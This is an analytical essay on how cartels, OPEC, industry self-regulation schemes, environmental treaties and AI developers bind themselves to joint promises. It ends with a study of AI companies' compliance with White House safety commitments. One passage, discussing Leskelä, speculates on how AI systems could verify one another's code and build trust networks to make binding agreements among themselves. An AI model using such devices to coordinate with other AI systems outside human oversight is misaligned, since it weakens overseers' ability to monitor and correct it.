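Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that the main difficulty is finding out who has cheated. Once rivals know about a price cut, they can match it, and the cheater gains nothing more.

A cartel member that secretly cuts its price is more likely to be caught if it offers the discount to many customers. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each discount, a firm that offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that offers it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. A firm that wants to cheat will therefore offer the discount to a few very large buyers. Stigler predicted that cartels would keep to their agreed prices better when selling to small shops than to chain stores. They should do especially well when selling to governments that open sealed bids in public, since everyone then sees every price.

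A seller who never hears of a rival's discount may still notice customers leaving, but some would have left anyway. Stigler considered two sellers who share 20 equal buyers, 95% of whom normally stay with their supplier. Under his rule for judging when a loss of customers is suspicious, a cheat could raise its sales by 6.9% before the other seller inferred a price cut. With 200 buyers, chance matters less, and the cheat could gain only 2.2%. With 20 buyers of whom only 80% are loyal, it could gain 12.6%.

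Stigler expected a price-cutting firm to claim innocence or blame a disobedient subordinate, much as rebel leaders who cheat say they lost control. His preferred remedy was to fix each firm's market share, inspect output, and make firms that sell too much compensate those that sell too little, so that a secret discount earns nothing. But the payments and production records also give prosecutors excellent evidence.

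### Delay and noise

Slow detection lets a cheat profit for longer. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, suppose that a cheat collects 5 for k rounds before permanent retaliation begins. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds in which the cheat collects 5 | Discount factor needed |
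|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The formula means that members must value a payoff on the day retaliation starts at least half as much as the same payoff today. A delay of a few months is therefore not a great problem for a healthy firm, but it could end the agreement if one member is close to bankruptcy or the manager who sets its prices is about to retire.

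Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, considered firms that never find out who cheated. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price may mean that somebody overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes this price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the war well, the extra risk deters overproduction.

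In Green and Porter's model, no firm cheats in equilibrium, so the firms know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They still punish one another, because overproducing would become worthwhile if they ever let a low price go unpunished. The firms think no worse of one another afterward, whereas in Kydd and Walter's model of peace talks, an attack ends the deal by changing the government's opinion of the rebel leaders.

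Poor information can make this expensive. In Green and Porter's illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance of dropping below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one, even though they have all kept their word. Green and Porter say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

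### How long cartels last

In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) compared a large number of studies and found average cartel lifespans of between 3.7 and 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. Makers of the pesticide aluminium phosphide tried to fix prices in January 1990 but had given up by November because one major producer would not cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

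Cheating ended fewer cartels than one would expect from Stigler's argument. Levenstein and Suslow found that the most common causes of failure were new competitors, attracted by the high prices, and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. The threat from new competitors grew with time, but experience sometimes made the disputes easier to settle, and some industries formed a series of cartels that each lasted longer than the one before.

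Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), looked at 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. It estimated how a cartel's features affected its risk of breaking up in a given year, and separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that died a "natural death" through defection, disagreement or new competition. A third of the cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their allocation, or had a similar arrangement, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that worked through a trade association were also less likely to die a natural death.

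Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Levenstein and Suslow wrote that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This doesn't refute Green and Porter, because a failing cartel has more cheating to punish. But it suggests that members who want an agreement to last should put their effort into audits and compensation, so that an ordinary bad month is not mistaken for cheating.

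The evidence on patience is mixed. In the 2011 study, cartels with a member on the verge of bankruptcy had trouble staying together, but market interest rates made no difference to otherwise stable cartels. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow later examined more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

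### Do OPEC's members keep to their quotas?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982. Its members ought to find it easier to keep an agreement than firms in a secret cartel do, since they are states that can negotiate openly and that no competition authority can prosecute.

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan concluded that OPEC has little or no effect on its members' output. He found that production exceeded quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, and that changes in quotas had little effect on production. He also found that countries did not cut production after joining, and that members pumped oil at about the same rate as comparable non-members, with Saudi Arabia as a possible exception. He thinks governments stay in OPEC because the widespread belief in its power brings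 them political benefits, such as prestige.

The 96% figure counts broken promises, but a country can break its promise and still limit its output. Suppose it could pump 5 million barrels a day, has a quota of 3 million, and pumps 3.5 million. It is cheating, but it also leaves 1.5 million barrels a day in the ground, perhaps because of the quota. Colgan's comparison with non-members therefore matters more to his case than his count of violations.

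Michael Levi, an energy analyst who criticised the paper, observed in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?* that there is remarkably little agreement about whether OPEC is any good at what it tries to do. In a reply that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan said he was claiming that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that OPEC has no influence.

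Some of the best evidence for restraint comes from production costs. In a competitive market, producers would generally extract the cheapest oil first. The economists John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker compared that order with what producers actually did between 1970 and 2014. Their data covered 13,248 oil fields, according to Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect*. They found that a lot of cheap oil in the Persian Gulf stayed in the ground while companies elsewhere extracted expensive oil. In the version published in 2019, they estimated the extra cost at $744 billion and attributed 14 to 22% of it to market power.

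This is good evidence that some OPEC members restrain output. It is weaker evidence that they do so because of a joint promise, since a producer as large as Saudi Arabia can raise the price by pumping less whether or not anyone else has promised to do the same.

### Leaving instead of cheating

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC and OPEC+, the wider alliance that includes Russia, on 1 May 2026. Just before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, the UAE was producing about 3.4 million barrels a day, and analysts thought it could produce about 5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Arab Emirates says it will leave OPEC* (2026). A table in Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025) lists the UAE's target for that quarter as 3.411 million.

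If those figures are right, the UAE was keeping its promise almost exactly, giving up some 1.6 million barrels a day of output. It had long complained that its quota was too low, and it was also falling out with Saudi Arabia over Yemen and investment. Counting quota violations would not have revealed that it was about to leave. Its departure could cut Opec's share of global crude output from 35% to 31%, according to American government figures in the Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

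The war makes it hard to judge whether the remaining members would keep their promises, because a country that cannot ship its oil stays within its quota whether or not it means to. Mint's *OPEC+ keeps December oil output unchanged* (2026) reported in November that most of the Gulf producers were still pumping well below their targets, after the fighting had disrupted their exports for months.

The alliance has adopted some of the devices that helped private cartels. In late 2025, eight members confirmed that they would make up for any overproduction since January 2024 by pumping less later. This is weaker than paying cash, since a government can keep postponing the cuts.

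OPEC+ also hired outside experts to measure how much each country can produce, as a basis for future quotas. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPEC Plus Adopts the Production Capacity Review as the Reference for 2027 Baselines* (2026) names the Dallas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton as the assessor for most members, though Iran relied on its own data. The experts put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low. Its oil minister said Iraq was negotiating for a higher ceiling, according to the Associated Press's *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

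Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reported that on 29 November 2026, OPEC+ ministers accepted the assessments as a reference but postponed the decision on 2027 production levels to 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows. Better measurement has not settled the argument over shares. The private cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied broke up over such arguments more often than over cheating.

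### The nuclear operators

American electricity companies had more success with a promise about safety. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran other American reactors realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk.

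INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, including experienced staff from other companies. They watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and give the plant a grade. INPO does not publish the grades, but Rees describes how its president showed them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so that each could see who ranked highest and lowest. A chief executive who might ignore an inspector's report found it much harder to ignore having the worst grade in front of the other chief executives.

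Money added to the embarrassment. The companies' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO's peer pressure. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, that pressure was not enough until the regulator acted. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders bluntly that they had failed, and the top executives soon left.

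Safety improved, with emergency reactor shutdowns falling from several per reactor a year around 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It is uncertain how much of this was due to INPO, because the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. The inspections also did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years.

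### The chemical companies

The American chemical industry also made a joint promise after a disaster, the December 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. In 1988 the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Companies pledged to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealings with local communities. The association did not require outside inspections in the early years, and it did not expel companies that fell short.

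Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the mandatory reports of toxic emissions to the American government from some 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry.

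By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members before the programme started and improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox argue that a pledge without sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation it brings and lets them neglect the work it requires.

Members' plants may have differed from other plants in ways the data did not capture, so the slower improvement could have had some other cause. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), using data up to 2001 and a method meant to deal with this problem, estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants.

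In a companion study, the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. The two findings are compatible because a member gains more by neglecting the emissions part of its pledge than the safety part. An explosion destroys the company's own property, makes the news, and is plainly somebody's fault, whereas lawful emissions drift away and cost the company little.

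In the early 2000s the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and to publish more performance data. This made it harder for a company to sign the pledge and then do nothing. But the auditors certify that a company has procedures for setting targets and checking its progress, so a company can pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. Certification is a plausible remedy, but there is little evidence on whether it reduced emissions, and less research on that question than on the programme's first decade.

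### Conditions that recur, and cases that are missing

The nuclear operators never had to negotiate shares, because one operator's safe reactor takes nothing from the others. The oil producers did, because each extra barrel that Iraq may sell is one that another member has to forgo if the total stays the same. This difference cannot fully explain the nuclear operators' success, since the chemical companies had no shares to negotiate either. The chemical companies had no inspectors, and a member that ignored the pledge had little to fear from the others.

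In the groups that lasted, members usually had information about one another that they did not have to take on trust. They could also discipline a member without ending the agreement, by making it compensate the others or by embarrassing its chief executive. Staying together also depended on what a member stood to lose or gain by leaving. A nuclear operator that quit INPO would have lost its insurance, while the UAE could expect leaving to let it sell more oil once shipping recovered.

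It is risky to infer much from these cases because of how researchers found them. Prosecutors caught most of the modern cartels in the studies. Suppose that half of all cartels would last one year and half would last nine, and that the authorities catch a tenth of those operating each year. They would catch 10% of the short-lived cartels and about 61% of the long-lived ones, so 86% of convicted cartels would be long-lived. But the best-hidden cartels may last for decades and never enter the data. Stigler suspected that older accounts similarly included too many collapses, because people have less reason to notice a cartel that avoids price-cutting.

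Recorded cartels lasted about five years on average, but nobody has a list of the agreements that rivals discussed and then dropped because they did not trust one another. If many such attempts left no record, the average overstates the prospects of a group making its first promise. The many recorded cartels that broke up within a year are probably a better guide for anyone deciding whether to rely on such a group.

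## Which devices can bind members who do not trust one another?

A group making its first joint promise has no record of kept agreements to reassure its members, but it may still be able to write the agreement so that each member would join and comply without trusting the others. Economists have studied this closely for environmental treaties, because no outside body can make countries comply with them.

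### Why only three of ten sign

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties of this kind. A simple case with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning. Ten countries fish the same sea. Each country that holds back its fleet for a season bears a cost of 5, and the extra fish this leaves are worth 2 to each of the ten.

Suppose each of ten countries can hold back, at a loss of 5 to itself and a gain of 2 to every country, itself included. A country acting alone would lose 5 to gain 2, so none does. Two countries that signed a treaty would each lose 5 to gain 4, and would soon give up. With three, each nets 6 − 5 = 1. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop and the leaver would get 0. A fourth country would net 8 − 5 = 3 by joining, but it gets 6 by staying out. Membership therefore stays at three, and the ten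 countries gain 45 in total. If all ten held back, each would net 15, or 150 in total.

Higher stakes make this worse. In models of this type, large treaties form mainly when they achieve little. If each country's restraint were worth 4 to every country instead of 2, full restraint would give each country 35, but only two would sign. If each country's restraint were worth only 0.6, nine would sign, and each signer would net only 0.4.

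Barrett also considered countries that deal with one another indefinitely. He required their agreement to be renegotiation-proof, meaning it could not rely on a punishment that all the members would prefer to cancel when the time came to carry it out. This rules out permanent retaliation, since after a breach everyone would do better to forgive and start again. He concluded from both of his models that treaties can do little to help when many countries share a resource.

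### Nothing binds until everyone joins

Suppose the fishing treaty has a clause under which it binds nobody until all ten countries have signed. Any one country can then block the treaty by refusing to sign. Each country gets 15 by signing and 0 by refusing, so all ten sign, however little they trust one another.

If one country refuses anyway, the other nine would each net 18 − 5 = 13 by going ahead without it, so they have a strong reason to drop the clause. The refuser would then get 18 instead of the 15 it would get by signing. If everyone expects this, the clause has no force, and the remaining nine face the same temptation to refuse, then the remaining eight, until the treaty is back to three members. Requiring unanimous consent to change the clause does not help, because all nine would consent. The clause would hold only if each of them stood to lose more than 13 by changing it, for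 example through damage to a reputation that they need elsewhere.

A threshold can also give one member great bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only once it had 55 members, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, it could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization.

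The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997, published as an article in 2000), Dixit and Olson objected that if agreements are truly voluntary, people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. Outcomes in their model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs could destroy the efficient equilibrium.

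In the fishing example, skill at bargaining can make things worse, because nine countries that bargain easily will also find it easy to agree to drop the clause. Without a clause, the ten may not even manage a treaty of three, because each would rather be one of the seven outside it. If they cannot agree on who should sign, and all behave alike, each signs with a probability of about 0.11 in equilibrium, so the chance that at least three sign is only about 8%.

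In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had subjects play a game of this kind. The groups fell short of the efficient outcome, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly when there were more players. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome.

Members can also make staying out less attractive. Once three countries have signed the fishing treaty, joining always leaves a country 3 worse off, so a penalty of slightly more than 3 on outsiders would bring everyone in. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with non-members in the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must likewise enforce both participation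 and compliance. But he warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate, linked agreements for individual gases instead.

One effect of divergent aims is that each member would like the others to do the work. A threshold deals with this problem, but it does not help if nobody knows who can sign for a country, or if the country's boats ignore the limit.

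### Offers that take effect together

Members can also make conditional promises separately, without negotiating a treaty. American states have done this in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member state passes a law promising its votes in the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president, to whoever wins the most votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when the states that have made it hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes. By April 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had joined, with a total of 209 votes.

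This threshold is more credible than the one in the fishing treaty. Members with 270 votes between them decide who becomes president, but if they went ahead with fewer, they could give up control of their own votes and still see the loser of the popular vote win, so they have little reason to start early. The compact also binds a state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term until the next president has qualified for office, so a state cannot leave in the middle of a campaign when its favoured candidate is about to lose. No election has yet tested this, and courts may have to decide whether the compact needs the consent of Congress.

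Economists have turned the same idea into a general procedure. In the version that Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, proposed, each member sends a message of the form "I will contribute if at least k members contribute in total". The procedure then binds the largest group whose conditions all hold. In the fishing example it could work like this:

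1. Three countries each offer to hold back if at least three do so. The other seven make no offer and get 6 each.
2. Six of the seven offer to hold back if all ten do. This changes nothing yet and exposes them to no risk.
3. The last country can now keep its 6, or make the same offer and get 15. It makes the offer, which binds all ten.
4. If one of the later seven withdraws, the conditions of the other six fail and only the first three still hold back, so the country that withdrew gets 6 instead of 15. If one of the first three withdraws, nobody holds back and it gets 0.

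The procedure avoids the trap of three because withdrawing one offer automatically cancels the others that depended on it. It would fail if the remaining nine members could quickly make new offers that required only nine participants.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) describes a device that also lets members choose how much to contribute. Each member sends two messages of the form "I am willing to contribute x units if the total is y". Its main theorem is that if members keep improving their offers and never make one that others could exploit, outcomes will eventually be Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In the laboratory, Oechssler and colleagues found that almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when subjects had complete information.

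An efficient outcome can still include free riders. If eight of the ten fishing countries hold back, the other two get 16 each, and full restraint would leave them 1 worse off. The outcome with eight therefore counts as efficient, as does the one with nine. In the experiment, the procedure set what the subjects paid, so the results show that people can find good conditional offers, but not that they would honour them. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026), a working paper marked "very preliminary", extends the theory to a much broader class of games but still assumes that the offers bind whoever makes them.

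*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) suggests using national law to bind countries. In its example, country A passes a law to cut one tonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a law to cut 8 billion tonnes if the world cuts at least 30 billion. The largest cuts that meet everyone's conditions are 10 billion tonnes for A and 8 billion each for B, C and D, so these become binding without a treaty. If D had passed no law, the total could not have reached 30 billion and no country would have had to cut anything.

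The cuts in this example add up to 34, so A could reduce its share to 6 without releasing the others. Offers that rise smoothly with what others do limit such reductions, and Heitzig and colleagues think they could also help deter non-compliance. They also note that countries already acting unconditionally have less left to offer. This seems a drawback, because it penalises the members most willing to help.

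Heitzig and colleagues tested the negotiation procedure on software agents that learned by trial and error, and assumed full compliance. In a simple model, the agents did significantly better than without it, though they did not reach the equilibria that the theory predicts. In a fuller model of the climate and the world economy, the results were "mixed and somewhat inconclusive". Heitzig and colleagues suspect that the learning method was too weak. They also say that feasibility in practice will depend on how well countries can enforce the cuts within their own borders and on how binding the laws are.

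Passing a law gives a country's promise a clear source of authority, and citizens may be able to enforce the law in court, though a later parliament can still repeal it. A coalition of militias has no comparable way to bind itself, so a conditional offer from the coalition is only another promise.

### Choosing a lawyer, or a program

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) asked how much conditional commitments could achieve if they were perfectly binding. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know one another's types.

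If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching to a tough one, because the other's lawyer would turn aggressive too. This works in a single encounter, whereas retaliation works only if the parties expect to meet again. But both spouses hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, since a flexible lawyer facing a tough one is just as aggressive, so neither spouse would gain by switching.

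Conditional promises must not be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to which device the other side chose, rather than to what that device ends up doing. They prove that in any two-party game with a finite number of options, suitable devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Their method extends to larger groups if the other members can coordinate how they punish one who deviates, which would be difficult for a loosely cohesive group.

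Their paper also describes a way to allocate something indivisible without a trusted umpire. Suppose two factions both want the chair of a joint council. Each puts a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope, and they sign a contract that gives the chair to the first faction if the numbers match and to the second if they differ. A faction that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting the chair, whatever the other picks.

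*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) replaces the lawyers with computer programs that can read each other's code. (A 2013 paper with the same title, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.) Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players get 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1.

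This rule is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will not cooperate if one contains an extra line. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. It works much like tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. At 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

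In these results, members need not worry about whether others will still want to comply later, because each member's device already fixes what that member will do. The results depend on everyone seeing which device each member chose. Kalai and colleagues point out that theorists disagree about what delegation can achieve when the other side cannot observe it. Lawyers and programs also don't help a group that cannot agree on who may instruct them.

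### Money as a hostage

Members who cannot tell whether the others intend to keep their promises can each put down a deposit that they forfeit if they cheat. For example, a fishing country that breaks its promise might save 5 and lose 2 from the smaller fish stock, so it gains 3 whatever the others do. If cheating would also forfeit a deposit of 4 held by a neutral bank, the country does better to comply. If only half of all breaches are detected, the deposit has to exceed 6 so that the expected loss is still greater than the gain.

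Requiring a deposit, or bond, does nothing to attract countries that refuse to pay it. The group can promise to return all deposits unless all ten countries pay, but then the threshold problem returns. The group also needs someone to hold the money and decide when a member has forfeited it. If the other members share a forfeited deposit, they have a reason to make false accusations. The holder may also accept a bribe, just as the third party in Schelling's example could be paid by the seller to release the buyer from his bet.

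Euro countries had a weaker version. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, they could demand an interest-free deposit from a member whose budget deficit stayed too high, and turn it into a fine if the deficit continued. In November 2003, finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany before demanding a deposit from either. Members paid nothing in advance, and the ministers who had to demand the money knew that their own countries could later face the same demand.

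Bonds work less well when leaders have only partial control over their members. With a deposit of 4, a leader who expects her boats to break the limit 40% of the time despite her best efforts can expect to lose an average of 1.6 a season, compared with 0.4 for a leader who expects breaches 10% of the time. The first leader may refuse to sign even though she means to comply. However, the other members can learn something about a leader's control from the size of the bond she will put down.

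### Arbitrators and delegates

An arbitrator can help even if it cannot punish anyone. Leskelä distinguishes arbitrators that punish parties for breaking agreements from those that only verify whether parties mean what they promise, and thinks parties with unusual aims may find the second kind easier to accept. If several parties of similar ability build the verifier together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it.

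The cost of verification limits what such a body can do. Moving from a three-country treaty to full restraint is worth 150 − 45 = 105 to the fishing countries, so they should pay at most 105 for an arbitrator that makes full restraint possible. They may struggle to raise even 20, because each would like the others to pay. An arbitrator also needs access to what happens inside each member, as an embedded evaluator (an independent assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company) is supposed to have. Otherwise it can certify only what the leaders say they intend.

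Members can instead hand the decision to a delegate with different incentives. If the ten countries let a commissioner set every fleet's limit, and judge her only by the total benefit, she will order restraint everywhere, since each act of restraint costs 5 and produces 20. Firms can also delegate in this way. Leskelä cites work by the economists Fershtman and Judd in which a manager responsible for keeping the company in the market, rather than for its profits, responds differently to rivals' threats.

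A delegate solves the problem of divergent aims for as long as she keeps her job. Each country would still gain 3 by taking back control of its own fleet, so it must be hard to dismiss her or leave her jurisdiction, as it is for central bank governors protected by several veto players. Unlike the other devices, a delegate may also give an uncoordinated group a single recognised representative. But she has no more control over the boats than the governments do, unless they give her inspectors.

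### Verification among AI systems

Leskelä mainly asks whether advanced AI systems could make more credible commitments to one another than people can. Leskelä doubts that reading each other's code would work for AI systems that developers produce by training, since these may be as hard to interpret as brains. Researchers have mostly failed to work out the behaviour of even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, from a map of its connections. A system might later redesign itself to be easier to read, but it could first make a change in its surroundings that a reader of its code would miss.

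Very simple automatic devices are easier to check. Leskelä's examples include Soviet systems thought capable of launching a nuclear strike from sensor readings with little human involvement. Such a device cannot depart from its set response, even when that response would be a mistake. Simple triggers are also too crude for most agreements, which have to allow for unforeseen circumstances.

A less demanding possibility is a network of partial trust. Suppose system A can verify B because they share many components, and B can vouch for C because of their long history together. A and C can then make an agreement through B, even though neither can check the other directly. Trust weakens as the chain gets longer. If each link is independently right 90% of the time, a chain of two links is right 81% of the time, and a chain of six only about 53%.

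The system in the middle may also expect a share of the gains. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula for dividing gains that rewards parties who connect others. If A and C can gain 12 from an agreement that only B can make possible, each of the three gets 4. Such a network suits a group with unclear command fairly well, since it needs no central authority. But the group may come to depend on a few well-connected members, and could fall apart if one of them left.

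Leskelä adds that checking a promise usually requires some help from the party that receives it. Someone who hopes to gain from a deal will give that help, but the target of a threat has a strong reason to withhold it. When verification takes effort or resources, it may therefore favour promises over threats. This is encouraging, though the essay is speculative and offers no experiments.

### Members that may slip

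In the fishing example so far, every country that tried to comply succeeded. Suppose instead that each of the ten countries tries to comply, but its fleet obeys only 95% of the time. If too few countries comply in a season, everyone stops and gets 0. The table shows the chance that enough countries comply when all ten try. It also compares the average payoff of a country that makes sure to comply with that of a country that cheats on purpose, while the other nine try to comply.

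| Countries that must comply | Chance that enough do | Average payoff from complying | Average payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 14.0 | 16.1 |

Requiring all ten countries to comply deters cheating, but accidents then make the agreement fail in two seasons out of five. Requiring only eight prevents nearly all those failures but gives countries a reason to cheat. Nine is the best choice here, because the agreement survives one accident and each country still has reason to comply in case another country's fleet breaches it by accident.

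If the fleets obeyed 99% of the time, requiring nine to comply would no longer deter cheating. A country could be nearly sure that the other nine would comply, and would average 16.4 by cheating but only 14.8 by complying. A group with more reliable members therefore needs the stricter rule. To choose the right rule, a group has to know roughly how much control its members have over their own people, but the members with the least control have the most reason to exaggerate it.

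## Have AI developers kept the safety promises they made together?

The leading AI companies have used hardly any of these devices. Before the White House accord of September 2026, they made two large joint promises about safety, one to the US government in 2023 and one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. No company put down a deposit, nobody appointed an arbitrator, and neither promise depended on how many other companies signed.

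### Five things that would help

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could turn safety into a collective action problem. Thorough testing takes time. If the first company to market gains the most, a company can improve its chances of being first by skimping on testing, which gives its rivals a reason to skimp too. They may all end up in the same positions in the race, but with riskier products.

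In their model, each of two companies either cooperates, by investing an acceptable amount in safety, or defects. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if the companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from joint restraint (a higher a), or lose less by being the only careful one (a higher b). It also becomes more likely if they gain less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower c) or if universal carelessness leads to a worse outcome (a lower d).

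If the payoffs are a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, a company should cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Raising either a or b by 2, or lowering either c or d by 2, reduces the required confidence to a half. A fine of 2 for carelessness lowers both c and d by 2, which reduces the required confidence to a third.

Askell and her co-authors expected close races to make cooperation harder, and warned that very rapid progress might leave companies in something more like a single-round game than a repeated one. They also noted that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. This last problem has affected both promises that followed.

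### What the companies told the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the trained parameters needed to copy a model. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

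The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it required little of a company slightly behind the leaders. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Neither version made anyone responsible for checking that companies kept their promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

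OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. The average was about 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
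| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

(The paper gives both figures for weight security. The gap matches the effect of scoring Palantir at zero in one count and at 100% in the other.)

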